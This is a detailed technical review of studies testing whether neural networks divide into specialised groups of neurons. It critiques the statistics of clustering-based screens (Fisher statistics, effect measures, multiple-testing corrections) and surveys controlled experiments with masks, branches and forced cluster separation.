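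Now suppose that all ten subclusters in a second network rank seventh out of 20, so that each does better than about two thirds of its random groups. The statistic is only 1.12, and the p value is about 0.3. With a sign test, which just counts how many subclusters fall in the better half, the first network's result would not be significant, but the second's p value would be 0.001.

Hod and colleagues know that their statistic behaves this way. They count a high value as a positive result even when the typical subcluster is no better than a random group, because it means that clustering has found some groups with unusual scores. This makes sense for a screen, but a significant Fisher statistic does not show that the network as a whole divides into specialised parts.

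The pattern in the first network could also arise from a clustering that merely sorts the neurons of a layer by how strongly they affect later layers. Removing a group of strong neurons would do a lot of damage and removing a group of weak ones would do almost none, so the subclusters would gather at both ends of the ranking. The Fisher statistic for importance would then be high even if no group had a function of its own. Testing the same ranks for unusually *unimportant* groups would have given 1.86 again. Publishing the full distribution of percentiles beside the statistic makes such cases visible, and Filan does this in his thesis for one of the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

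### Combining networks and correcting for many tests

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hod and colleagues trained five networks in each condition, which gives five p values to combine. If they had applied Fisher's method again, one extreme network could have determined the result. For example, Fisher's method combines p values of 0.0000000001, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 into a p value of less than one in a million, although four of the five are far from significant.

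The test instead uses the mean of the five p values, which is 0.48 in this example. This mean isn't itself a p value, because the average of five random numbers between 0 and 1 is usually close to 0.5 and rarely very low. The Bates distribution describes how such averages vary, so it can be used to convert the mean into a corrected p value. For a mean x of up to 0.2, the corrected value is (5x)⁵/120. Five p values of 0.2, none notable alone, therefore give a corrected p value of about 0.008. The mean of 0.48 is corrected to 0.44, so the single extreme network no longer makes the result significant.

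Anyone who wants to reproduce this step should not copy the formula for the Bates distribution from the paper, which contains a misprint. For the average of n numbers, the general formula is:

P(mean ≤ x) = (1/n!) Σ (−1)ᵏ C(n, k) (nx − k)ⁿ, summing over k from 0 to the largest whole number not above nx

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The paper misprints the final exponent as n − 1. With five networks, the printed formula never gives a value above about 0.12, but the paper reports corrected p values of up to 1.00, so the researchers evidently used the right formula in their calculations.

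The ImageNet results need no such step, because Hod and colleagues tested one ready-made network of each type. Their p values apply only to those networks, and another training run might give a different result.

The last correction is for the number of tests. Six types of network, four ways of clustering and up to four scores give 80 p values. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about four of the 80 would look significant even if clustering never did better than chance. Hod and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. It sorts the p values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05/80. The largest p value that does not exceed its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. Here that was the 40th, whose threshold is 0.025. Half of the tests were therefore significant, and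 on average no more than about two of these should be false positives if the individual p values are sound.

### The effect measure

The Fisher statistic uses only ranks, so a subcluster that narrowly beats all 19 random groups counts as much as one that beats them tenfold. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, which compares the sizes of the scores. If x is the subcluster's score and m is the mean score of its random groups, the effect measure is the average over subclusters of

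2x/(x + m)

They prefer this to the plain ratio x/m because m can be zero, for example when removing the random groups has no effect on accuracy for any of them. Removing a subcluster sometimes raises accuracy slightly, in which case they set x to zero. The result lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 when x and m are the same. Near 1, its distance from 1 is about half the relative difference between x and m, so a value of 1.05 for a single subcluster means that its score is about 10% higher than the random mean.

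Hod and colleagues also use 1 as the dividing line for the average. They interpret an average above 1 for accuracy drop, class-wise range and visualisation score, or below 1 for entropy, as more specialisation than in random groups. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that this line is in the wrong place. The formula is concave in x, meaning that it rises more slowly as x grows. Raising x from m to 2m increases the value from 1 to 1.33, while lowering x from m to 0 reduces it from 1 to 0. Scores equally far above and below m therefore don't cancel out in the average.

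Suppose the subclusters are no different from random groups, and any group scores either 0 or 2m with equal probability. The average score is m, but the average effect measure is (0 + 1.33)/2 = 0.67. If groups score 0.5m or 1.5m, the average is 0.93, and if they score 0.9m or 1.1m, it is 0.997. When the spread is modest, the expected value falls below 1 by about a quarter of the squared relative spread, where relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Error in m, which is estimated from only 19 groups, raises the expected value, but this effect is roughly 19 times smaller.

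The bias makes it harder to detect importance, or coherence measured by class-wise range or visualisation score. It could be large for ablation scores, because ablating most groups may do almost no damage while ablating a few may do a lot. An effect measure of 0.9 for accuracy drop is therefore not good evidence that subclusters are less important than random groups. A value reliably above 1 is stronger evidence than it seems, because the bias lowers the measure.

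For entropy, the same bias makes a finding of coherence more likely. In VGG-19, a larger member of the VGG family, one clustering method has an entropy effect measure of 0.996 with a standard error of 0.001. Hod and colleagues mark this as suggesting coherence because it is more than two standard errors below 1. But random groups would produce the same average if their entropies had a relative spread of about 13%. A fairer baseline would be easy to compute by treating each random group in turn as the subcluster, measuring its effect against the others, and averaging the results. The real subclusters could then be compared with that average instead of with 1.

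Filan explains that the standard errors apply to each effect measure as an estimate of the mean over all the networks that such training could produce. For ImageNet there is only one network of each type, so the standard error can reflect only the differences between subclusters within that network and gives little information about how much another network would differ.

### Whether the results are independent

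Two of these calculations assume independence. One is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which, as Hod and colleagues describe it, relies on all experiments being independent. Their experiments are not, because the four clustering methods divide the same networks, both ablation scores come from the same damaged networks, and both visualisation scores come from the same images. The procedure remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version allows for any kind of dependence, but divides every threshold by about five when there are 80 tests. Applied to the published p values, it would keep 35 of the 40 significant results, removing one for accuracy drop and all four for entropy.

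The chi-squared calculation is more affected by dependence between subclusters, because it treats each one as independent evidence. The subclusters of a layer divide a fixed set of neurons, so what one contains affects what the others can contain. For example, if a layer has a single indispensable neuron, exactly one subcluster will contain it. When that subcluster ranks high, the others tend to rank lower. This dependence makes the total less variable than the calculation assumes, so the test becomes more conservative.

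Coherence results for subclusters in the same layer can depend on each other. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that respond to the left half of an image and two that respond to the right, and the four are divided at random into two pairs. One time in three, one pair contains both left-hand neurons and the other contains both right-hand neurons. Otherwise, both pairs are mixed. The pairs always succeed or fail together, so they provide one piece of evidence, but the calculation counts them as two. Subclusters in neighbouring layers may also be related, particularly if they come from the same cluster.

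Positive dependence makes p values too small. If the ten subclusters in the earlier example carried only as much information as five independent ones, a statistic of 1.86 would have a p value of 0.046 instead of 0.011, which is above the cut-off of 0.025. Many of the published p values are so small that a correction of this size wouldn't matter, but those just below the cut-off could rise above it.

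Hod and colleagues describe their test as conservative because the ranks are coarse. With 20 possible ranks, −ln p has a mean of 0.98 and a variance of 0.85, while the chi-squared calculation assumes 1 for both. The test would therefore be slightly too cautious if the subclusters were independent, but the margin is small. With 64 subclusters, an average correlation of about 0.003 between their values of −ln p would raise the variance of the total to the assumed level.

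A researcher could avoid this problem by randomly reassigning all the neurons in each layer to groups of the original sizes, and repeating this 19 times, instead of drawing 19 separate random groups for each subcluster. Each reassignment would yield a Fisher statistic. Because the random groups would divide up each layer as the real subclusters do, comparing the real statistic with these 19 would not require assuming that the subclusters are independent. This would take the same number of measurements, but with only 19 reassignments the p value for a network could not fall below 0.05.

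## What the test found in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues ran the test on six types of image classifier. They trained five fully connected networks and five small convolutional networks on MNIST, and five VGG networks with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. The other three, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18, were already trained on ImageNet. VGG-19 has no ablation results and ResNet18 has no visualisation results, so only four types went through both kinds of test.

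The table gives the Fisher statistics. In each pair, the first figure comes from clustering the whole network and the second from clustering each layer separately. An asterisk marks a figure that is not significant after correcting for multiple tests. For the two class-based scores, the table gives the lowest and highest of the four figures and, in brackets, how many of the four are significant.

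| Network | Accuracy drop, by weights | Accuracy drop, by activity | Visualisation score, by weights | Visualisation score, by activity | Class-wise range | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13, 2.05 | 1.46, 1.69 | 1.32, 1.21 | 1.34, 1.36 | 0.91–1.03 (0) | 0.92–1.23 (3) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29, 1.10* | 1.73, 1.46 | 1.10*, 1.02* | 1.09*, 1.05* | 0.70–0.94 (0) | 0.90–0.99 (0) |
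| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50, 1.15 | 1.40, 1.56 | 1.46, 1.00* | 2.34, 2.67 | 0.97–2.12 (2) | 0.97–1.12 (1) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54, 2.15 | 1.89, 1.66 | 1.72, 1.90 | 1.83, 1.85 | 0.49–0.70 (0) | 0.98–1.19 (0) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91, 2.23 | 1.87, 2.01 | – | 0.98–1.10 (0) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42, 1.29 | 1.30, 1.31 | – | – | 0.92–1.13 (0) | – |

The statistic would be 0.98, the value expected by chance, if every subcluster in a network ranked eighth out of 20. It would be 1.29 if they all ranked sixth and 2.59 if they all ranked second.

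Accuracy drop was significant in 19 of 20 tests and visualisation score in 15 of 20. The class-based scores were significant much less often, with two significant results for class-wise range and four for entropy. All four entropy results were marginal, with p values between 0.013 and 0.025.

### Important groups

The evidence of importance was strongest for VGG-16. Its effect measures for accuracy drop range from 1.06 to 1.21, so its subclusters were more important than random groups on average, and some were exceptionally important. If they all had the same advantage, the accuracy drop from removing one would be about 13% to 52% larger than the drop from removing an average random group. The published tables contain ranks and ratios, not the drops themselves, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical removal lowered accuracy by one percentage point or thirty.

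ResNet18 gave a weaker result. Its Fisher statistics of 1.29 to 1.42 are significant, but its effect measures are between 0.93 and 0.98. Clustering produced more groups of high importance than chance would, but the average group was not unusually important. Because the effect measure is biased downwards, values this close to 1 do not show that the average group was less important than a random one. The network's design may also have weakened the result. Its skip connections carry activations past some layers, and Hod and colleagues treat a channel that feeds several layers as several separate neurons. Removing a group may therefore leave another route for the same information.

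Mixed results like this are common. In 13 of the 20 conditions, the effect measure for accuracy drop is below 1, and in 12 of those 13 the Fisher statistic is significant.

The most extreme case is the CIFAR-10 networks when clustered as a whole by weights. For accuracy drop, the Fisher statistic is 1.50 and the effect measure only 0.68. For class-wise range, they are 2.12 and 0.41. The class-wise range figures are by far the strongest sign of class-specific groups in the study, but they are probably misleading, because together they imply that a few subclusters had very large ranges and many had almost none.

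Nearly inactive channels could produce this pattern. These networks were trained with an L2 penalty, which in some of the earlier clustering experiments left small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest. Clustering by weights would group such channels together, so the subclusters would differ in how strongly their channels affect the output. Subclusters would then rank near the top or the bottom even if none had a function of its own.

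### Coherent in features but not in classes

The visualisation scores suggest that many subclusters respond to a common pattern. The scores are significant in every condition for the fully connected networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, but the effects are small, with effect measures reaching only 1.03 in the fully connected networks and 1.10 in VGG-19. The effect measures are much larger for CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activity, at 1.33 and 1.38, which means one image could excite a subcluster about twice as strongly as a random group.

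None of the four conditions gave a significant result for the small convolutional networks. When the researchers clustered these networks' neurons by activity, the subclusters scored about 13% lower on average than random groups. Hod and colleagues describe the visualisation score as reliably significant, which is too strong given these results. Three of the four clusterings of the same networks contained unusually important groups, so a group can be important without being measurably coherent.

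VGG-16 has the lowest figures for class-wise range, from 0.49 to 0.70. A figure of 0.49 is about what the network would get if every subcluster ranked thirteenth out of 20. Removing a subcluster did more damage than removing a random group, but spread the damage more evenly over the classes.

One explanation is that the groups detect features that many classes share. A group that responds to curves would help the network recognise wheels, cups and snakes, so losing it would reduce accuracy on all three. *Branch Specialization*, an article on networks whose layers are split into separate branches, offers some support for this. It reports that neurons with related functions collect in the same branch, and presents evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches. Lange and colleagues also suggest that finding modules that reflect structure in the inputs may be a different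 goal from finding modules that reflect structure in the outputs, in which case a screen could achieve the first without the second.

Filan objects that if neurons represent high-level features that people can understand, some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others. Fur, for example, is useful for recognising dogs and cats but not lorries. A group of neurons that detected fur should therefore have a large class-wise range. Shared features would explain the result only if they were useful for nearly every class, as edges and simple textures might be.

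The choice of layers may explain part of the result. The graphs of the convolutional networks leave out the final fully connected layers, which turn features into a class decision. Class-specific groups may be most common in those layers. The Fisher statistic also pools early and late layers, so it could miss a few such groups in the last convolutional layers. But the graphs of the fully connected MNIST networks include every layer, and their class-wise ranges were no better than chance.

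The class-wise range may also be lower for more important groups, because no class can lose more accuracy than it had. Suppose that removing a random group lowers accuracy by 90 percentage points in the worst-affected class and raises it by 10 in another, for a range of 100. Removing a more damaging group might lower accuracy by 95 points in the worst-affected class and by 5 in the least affected, for a range of only 90. In VGG-16, ranking the four clusterings by their Fisher statistic for class-wise range gives the reverse of their order for accuracy drop. Either this limit on the score or groups with a general function would produce that pattern. The accuracy drops for each class would help to distinguish the two explanations.

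### Clustering by weights and clustering by activity

Clustering by weights worked about as well as clustering by activity, which somewhat surprised Hod and colleagues because a graph of weights contains no information about how the network behaves on real images. Averaged over all networks, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop is 1.66 for clustering by weights and 1.55 for clustering by activity. For visualisation score, the averages are 1.49 and 1.74. This second difference comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 networks, and without them both averages are 1.55.

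It makes sense that the two methods would agree, because a neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to. Clustering by weights tends to group neurons that connect strongly to the same neighbours. Neurons that take their input from the same sources often respond to related patterns.

On CIFAR-10, clustering by weights gave visualisation statistics of 1.46 for the whole network and 1.00 layer by layer, compared with 2.34 and 2.67 for clustering by activity. The 1.00 is no better than chance, probably because these networks' weights contain few clusters. In Filan's tests, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were not reliably easier to divide than their shuffled copies unless training included both dropout and pruning, and Hod and colleagues mention no pruning.

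The importance results are broadly consistent with this explanation. Small convolutional networks also tended to fail the shuffle test when they had no L2 penalty, and clustering them by weights found fewer important groups than clustering them by activity. Fully connected networks and ImageNet networks usually passed the shuffle test, and for them clustering by weights did at least as well overall as clustering by activity. This pattern comes from a handful of network types, not a planned comparison, but it suggests running a shuffle test before relying on clusters made from weights.

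Casper and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in their workshop paper and conclude that image classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet are often highly clusterable and locally specialised. However, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues find in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that the spectral clusters of pre-trained models interact a great deal. Both findings can be true, because a network may be easier to divide than its shuffled copies and still have many strong links between its clusters. Golechha and colleagues also trained models to form clusters that interact less. Those models needed smaller circuits (sets of components that carry out a particular computation), but their clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks.

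Changing the number of clusters made little difference in the CIFAR-10 tests, which the researchers repeated with 8 and 12 clusters instead of 16. The visualisation statistics for clustering by activity stayed between 2.34 and 2.73. Clustering each layer by weights gave less stable results. The result for accuracy drop was significant with 16 clusters (p = 0.021) but not with 8 (p = 0.27) or 12 (p = 0.20), so the significant result is weak evidence. Some effect measures also differ between the first version of the paper and Filan's thesis. When the whole network is clustered by weights into eight clusters, the effect measure for class-wise range is 0.43 in the first version and 0.27 in the thesis, though both are far below 1.

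### Groups of near-copies

Neurons that nearly duplicate one another could pass both tests without performing any interesting sub-task. Suppose a layer of 64 channels contains four near-copies of a detector for vertical strokes. Either kind of clustering will tend to group them, and a single image can excite all four, so the subcluster looks coherent. It also looks important, because removing it removes the network's only way of detecting vertical strokes. Removing a random group of four channels almost always leaves at least one copy, since the chance that the group contains all four is one in 635,376.

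Hod and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is that clustering by activity groups correlated neurons directly, so it should find near-copies more easily than clustering by weights. If near-copies explained the results, clustering by activity should produce more important and more coherent groups, but overall it does not.

This is reasonable evidence for the fully connected networks and the ImageNet networks. But it depends on clustering by weights mostly missing near-copies, even though neurons with nearly the same weights will tend to end up in the same cluster. It also fails for the visualisation scores on CIFAR-10, where clustering by activity did far better. The study's largest coherence result comes from these CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained with dropout. As Filan notes, dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons.

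The second reply depends on a comparison with CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty. Hod and colleagues expect an L2 penalty to increase duplication too, because it encourages each neuron to draw on many neurons in the previous layer, so networks without either should contain fewer near-copies. They report that these networks often had more importance and coherence, which would count against the objection.

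The published figures do not support this reply, because the revised paper's tables of ablation and visualisation results contain the same numbers for the unregularised networks. Fisher statistics of 1.27, 0.94, 1.48 and 1.76 appear under both accuracy drop and visualisation score, and the figures for class-wise range reappear under entropy. The effect measures match too. Four different measurements would not agree in this way, so one table must contain the wrong figures.

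The duplicated figures probably belong to visualisation score, because their standard errors are only 0.003 to 0.007. For the regularised CIFAR-10 networks, the standard errors of the effect measures are 0.004 to 0.011 for visualisation score and 0.030 to 0.066 for accuracy drop. If so, the ablation results for the unregularised networks are missing. Neither the first version of the paper nor Filan's thesis contains a correction. The first version gives the unregularised networks' accuracy but does not compare their scores with those of the regularised ones, and the thesis repeats the duplicated figures.

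If the figures are visualisation scores, they favour the objection:

| Clustering | Fisher statistic, with dropout and L2 penalty | Fisher statistic, without either |
|---|---|---|
| By weights, whole network | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| By weights, each layer | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| By activity, whole network | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| By activity, each layer | 2.67 | 1.76 |

Coherence falls in all four conditions, and most for clustering by activity, as expected if near-copies had raised the scores. The entropy figures are evidence against this explanation in three of the four conditions, but the differences are small. If the duplicated figures belonged to accuracy drop instead, two would be higher than in the regularised networks and two lower, which would also be inconclusive.

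Near-copies are unlikely to explain the whole result, because clustering by activity still gives 1.48 and 1.76 without dropout or the penalty, well above chance. The unregularised networks were also more accurate (90.3% to 90.9%, compared with 82.8% to 86.6%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of duplication. A more direct check would compare each subcluster with other groups whose neurons are equally correlated. If the subcluster still scored higher, similarity between its neurons could not be the only reason.

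### Whether anyone has described the groups

A group that fits the idealised modular network should be both important and coherent. Hod and colleagues pool the ranks for each score separately, so their statistics do not show how often the same subcluster ranked well on both. VGG-16's figures are high enough to make some overlap likely. In the fully connected networks, where the visualisation effects are slight, most of the important groups could be different from the coherent ones.

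The researchers acknowledge that their procedure does not identify how groups relate to one another, and that even a group that can be described abstractly may not help much in understanding the network.

Neither the paper nor Filan's chapter on these experiments reports a closer examination of the groups that scored well. Hod and colleagues show the preferred images of some subclusters beside those of random groups, but they do not say what sub-task any of these subclusters performs. They also do not count how many groups in a sample of high scorers a person can describe correctly, so we cannot estimate the screen's false positive rate from these results, even for VGG-16, where the statistical evidence is strongest.

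## Controlled experiments where the specialisation is known or built in

Researchers cannot measure how often a screen is wrong on an ordinary image classifier, because nobody knows which of its groups of neurons have a describable function. They can instead train a network on a task with obvious parts and check whether the groups match those parts. They can also force a network into separate groups and check whether each group develops its own function.

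With the first approach, the researcher knows the parts of the task but not how the network solves it. Adding two digits has three obvious parts, but a network could instead use a layer of 100 neurons that each detect one pair of digits. Finding the expected parts is therefore more informative than not finding them, because a failure could mean either that clustering missed them or that the network doesn't contain them.

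### Two digits in one image

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this by training networks on the two-digit sums described earlier and on pairs of clothing images, whose class numbers the network also adds. For comparison, they trained networks on pairs of images from the same class, labelled with that class, so the network needs to read only one image of each pair. If the suspicion is right, networks trained on sums should be easier to divide into clusters.

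The table shows how far the average n-cut of the trained networks fell below that of their shuffled copies. The number in brackets is how many of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their copies. The first column of results is for ordinary images with one picture.

| Images | One picture | Two of the same class | Sum of two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.14 (5) | 0.06 (2) | 0.44 (5) |
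| Digits, pruned | 0.30 (5) | 0.11 (3) | 0.72 (5) |
| Clothing | 0.20 (5) | 0.14 (4) | 0.37 (5) |
| Clothing, pruned | 0.35 (5) | 0.35 (4) | 0.41 (5) |

The digit results match what Filan and colleagues predicted. The gap is widest for sums and narrowest when the two digits match, so having two pictures in the image does not explain it. The effect is weaker for clothing, and after pruning the three tasks hardly differ. The prediction also holds only when the n-cuts are compared with those of the shuffled copies. The n-cuts themselves are lower for sums of digits but slightly higher for sums of clothing classes.

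Two other differences could contribute to the result. First, the sums are harder. Accuracy is about 93% for sums of digits and 99% for matching digits, and about 72% and 94% for clothing. A network with more to learn may arrange its weights more distinctively whatever the parts of its task, since networks that memorised random labels also passed the shuffle test. Second, the graphs of these networks include the input pixels. First-layer neurons that respond to the left half of the input are strongly linked to its pixels, which lowers the n-cut even if information from the two halves mixes immediately afterwards.

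The results for convolutional networks fit this second possibility. These networks partly discard the position of a pattern, so Filan and colleagues placed the two pictures in separate input channels, like the red and green parts of a colour photograph. Only four of the 20 networks trained on sums passed the shuffle test, and none of the 20 trained on matching pictures did. The graph of a convolutional network leaves out the input layer, so the test can detect separation only among the later channels.

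Filan and colleagues also tried a task without images. The inputs are two numbers, x and y, and each of the 512 outputs is a different sum of terms such as x, y² and x²y. Each non-constant term appears in 256 of the outputs, so a network could compute it once and reuse it. Of 30 networks, 28 passed the shuffle test, including eight of the ten with an L1 penalty. No fully connected network with that penalty had passed on images of single digits or clothing. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the shared terms caused the clusters, because there was no comparison task without them.

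These results don't show what the clusters do, so Hod and colleagues examined this directly in the networks trained on sums of digits. For each first-layer neuron, they computed the correlation between its activation and the brightness of every pixel, which gives a picture of what the neuron tracks. They then averaged the pictures within each cluster, first reversing the sign of any picture that was mostly opposite to the others so that neurons tracking the same pixels in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out.

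With all four clustering methods, the clusters showed a stronger preference for one half of the image than random groups did. A random group usually mixes neurons that read the left with neurons that read the right, so its average picture covers both halves. The clusters therefore matched two of the three expected parts of the task, reading the left digit and the right digit. Hod and colleagues did not use the pictures to look for a group that adds the digits.

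This is an easy test for a clustering method because the two digits are chosen independently, so neurons that respond to opposite halves of the image are nearly uncorrelated, unlike detectors for objects that often appear in the same photograph. Hod and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. They could instead have computed the share of each picture's squared correlation that falls in the left half and ranked it against random groups, as they did for their other scores.

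### Learning a mask for a chosen function

A more direct approach is to name a function and search for the smallest part of the network that performs it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) search over individual weights rather than neurons. In their view, neurons mainly carry signals, and two computations may share them while using different weights.

Their method starts with a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged:

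1. Give every weight a score l, which makes the probability of keeping that weight 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). At the start, this probability is 0.9.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps or removes each weight according to these probabilities.
3. Run the masked network on examples of the chosen function only, such as additions.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the error plus α times the sum of all the scores. The second part pushes every score down, so a weight survives only if the function needs it.
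5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

The mask must either keep or remove each weight, because shrinking weights by arbitrary amounts might make the network compute something new. This binary choice has no gradient to train with, so Csordás and colleagues use the gradient of a smooth approximation.

Researchers also test the network with the mask inverted, which removes exactly the weights the mask kept. If the mask for a function preserves that function and the inverted mask destroys it, the weights are sufficient and necessary for it. This is stronger evidence that the weights perform the function than a high importance score, but the researcher must guess the function in advance.

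The researchers looked for specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever the same function is needed. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicates which operation to perform. They tried a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps.

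Both networks shared many weights between the two operations in the input and output layers, but fewer in the middle layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers applied the mask for one operation to the feedforward network, it tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks have some tendency to specialise, though perhaps not enough to stop later training on one operation from damaging the other.

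To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could use the same adder for both sums. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after the researchers removed weights.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
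| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of 1%, so both networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. The result was the same when the researchers gave the LSTM the two pairs one after the other, which removed any advantage of working on both at once.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse with MNIST digits whose pixels they had rearranged. They trained one network on a series of rearrangements and froze the weights it used for each one. Only the first layer has to change to undo a rearrangement, but the network kept using new weights in later layers until it ran short of free ones. They argue that reuse requires sending information from different places to the same weights in the same format, which ordinary networks have difficulty learning to do.

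Whether two computations shared weights therefore depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on what they computed. This may also explain why the networks Filan and colleagues trained on a mixture of digits and lines were no easier to divide than networks trained on lines alone. The digits and lines used the same pixels, whereas the two digits in a sum used different ones.

A screen may therefore find several groups that perform the same sub-task. A person would say that the network that computes a + b and c + d has one skill, addition. Removing either set of weights ruins one of the sums, so a screen could find two important groups. Both findings would be correct, but counting the groups would overstate the number of different functions.

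A network may also lack separate parts for the components a person sees in a task. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into sequences of moves. They trained networks on a random sample of all commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appears only alone, while other verbs also appear with modifiers such as "twice". If the network handled "twice" with a general rule, the mask would have to keep that rule to handle "walk twice", and "jump twice" would still work.

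Accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the subset. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move, so the network had used weights specific to those combinations. Masks trained on easy mathematics problems also removed weights needed for harder problems of the same type. A screen that finds no group for "twice" in such a network could therefore be correct.

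In a final experiment, Csordás and colleagues looked for weights that serve a single class in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class. Accuracy fell substantially on the missing class but hardly changed on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

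Hod and colleagues found little evidence that their clusters were class-specific, but this is compatible with the result from Csordás and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues searched for weights that affect one class, while Hod and colleagues grouped whole neurons without using the labels. A neuron can belong to no particular class and still have some weights that matter for only one, so a network may have class-specific structure that doesn't appear in its clusters of neurons.

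### Separate branches, and faces among objects

Some networks are divided by design. To spread the work over two processors, AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, splits its first two layers into two branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. During training, one branch developed neurons that detect black-and-white stripes, and the other developed neurons that detect colour.

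In *Branch Specialization*, Chelsea Voss and colleagues found the same split every time they retrained AlexNet, as well as in other networks with two early branches and in networks trained on photographs of places. They found stronger examples in InceptionV1, where most layers have four branches. One layer has nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white, all in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 neurons related to curves are in a branch with 96 of its 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰, respectively.

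The researchers chose these categories after looking at the neurons, which makes a striking pattern easier to find, but probabilities this small make chance an unlikely explanation. A more serious alternative is that both branches use larger grids of weights than their neighbours, and larger grids might suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that grid size cannot be the whole explanation, because the two layers contain similar features, yet one branch specialises in colour and the other in curves. In the later layers of AlexNet, they saw only dozens of small clusters and were not confident that the pattern was real.

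They then tested whether the same division exists without branches. They applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1 network that has no branches there. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. They therefore predicted that four branches would divide by detail as well as colour, and a small network with four branches seemed to confirm this.

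This calculation is closely related to spectral clustering of a graph of weights, so it is good evidence that clustering by weights can recover functional differences in a network's early layers. However, the evidence only concerns which features are grouped together, as Voss and colleagues did not remove a branch to check which part of the task depended on it.

Dobs, Martinez, Kell and Kanwisher (2022) trained a network without branches to recognise both faces and objects, to see whether it would separate the two. According to *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, functional specialisation like the brain's emerged. *A tale of two lexica* describes a related experiment in which they trained two networks of the same design, one on faces and one on objects. Each did worse than the other network on the task it wasn't trained for. The best features for faces are evidently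 not the best for objects, so a network that must recognise both can benefit from reserving some of its neurons for each.

A preference for faces is weak evidence of specialisation by itself. At the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues reported that some neurons in an untrained AlexNet with randomly rearranged weights responded selectively to faces when compared with 15 other classes. Researchers who use selectivity as evidence of specialisation therefore need to compare trained networks with untrained ones, and also check that removing the selective neurons harms face recognition more than object recognition.

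### Forcing clusters apart

If separate wiring produced separate functions, a researcher could create specialised groups by training a network to keep its clusters apart. Golechha and colleagues tested this with a measure of separation that they call clusterability, C. They divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into k matching clusters and compute:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

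If weights within clusters are 0.9 and weights between clusters are 0.1, C is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, while the share of absolute weight inside the clusters is 0.90. Because C squares the weights, a few large weights between clusters lower it much more than many small ones do.

For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a C of about 0.6, compared with a chance level of 0.5. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was also 0.60 with two clusters, but with four it was 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

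The chance level of 1/k assumes that all clusters are the same size. If one cluster contained 72% of a layer's inputs and outputs and the other 28%, randomly arranged weights would give a C of 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. A C of 0.6 is therefore evidence that a network separates its clusters only if the clusters are of similar size or shuffled copies score lower. This strengthens Golechha and colleagues' finding that the clusters of ordinary networks interact a great deal.

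Golechha and colleagues divided layers into four equal clusters of neighbouring neurons before training. To force the clusters apart, they then rewarded the network for a high C as well as for correct answers. In Pythia-70m, C reached 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A small network trained on modular addition separated its clusters completely and still solved the task, apparently with the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

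The researchers tested whether each cluster was sufficient for recognising a class by switching off all the others, and whether it was necessary by switching off that cluster alone. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, arbitrary groups in a network without the extra training also specialised in particular classes, and separating the clusters had not made them more specialised.

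Even the result for trucks may not involve recognising them, because a cluster might simply push the network towards the answer "truck". With only that cluster on, the network might call every image a truck and score 100% on trucks. With the cluster off, it might never answer "truck" and score zero. Accuracy on each class cannot rule this out, but counting how often the network wrongly answers "truck" could.

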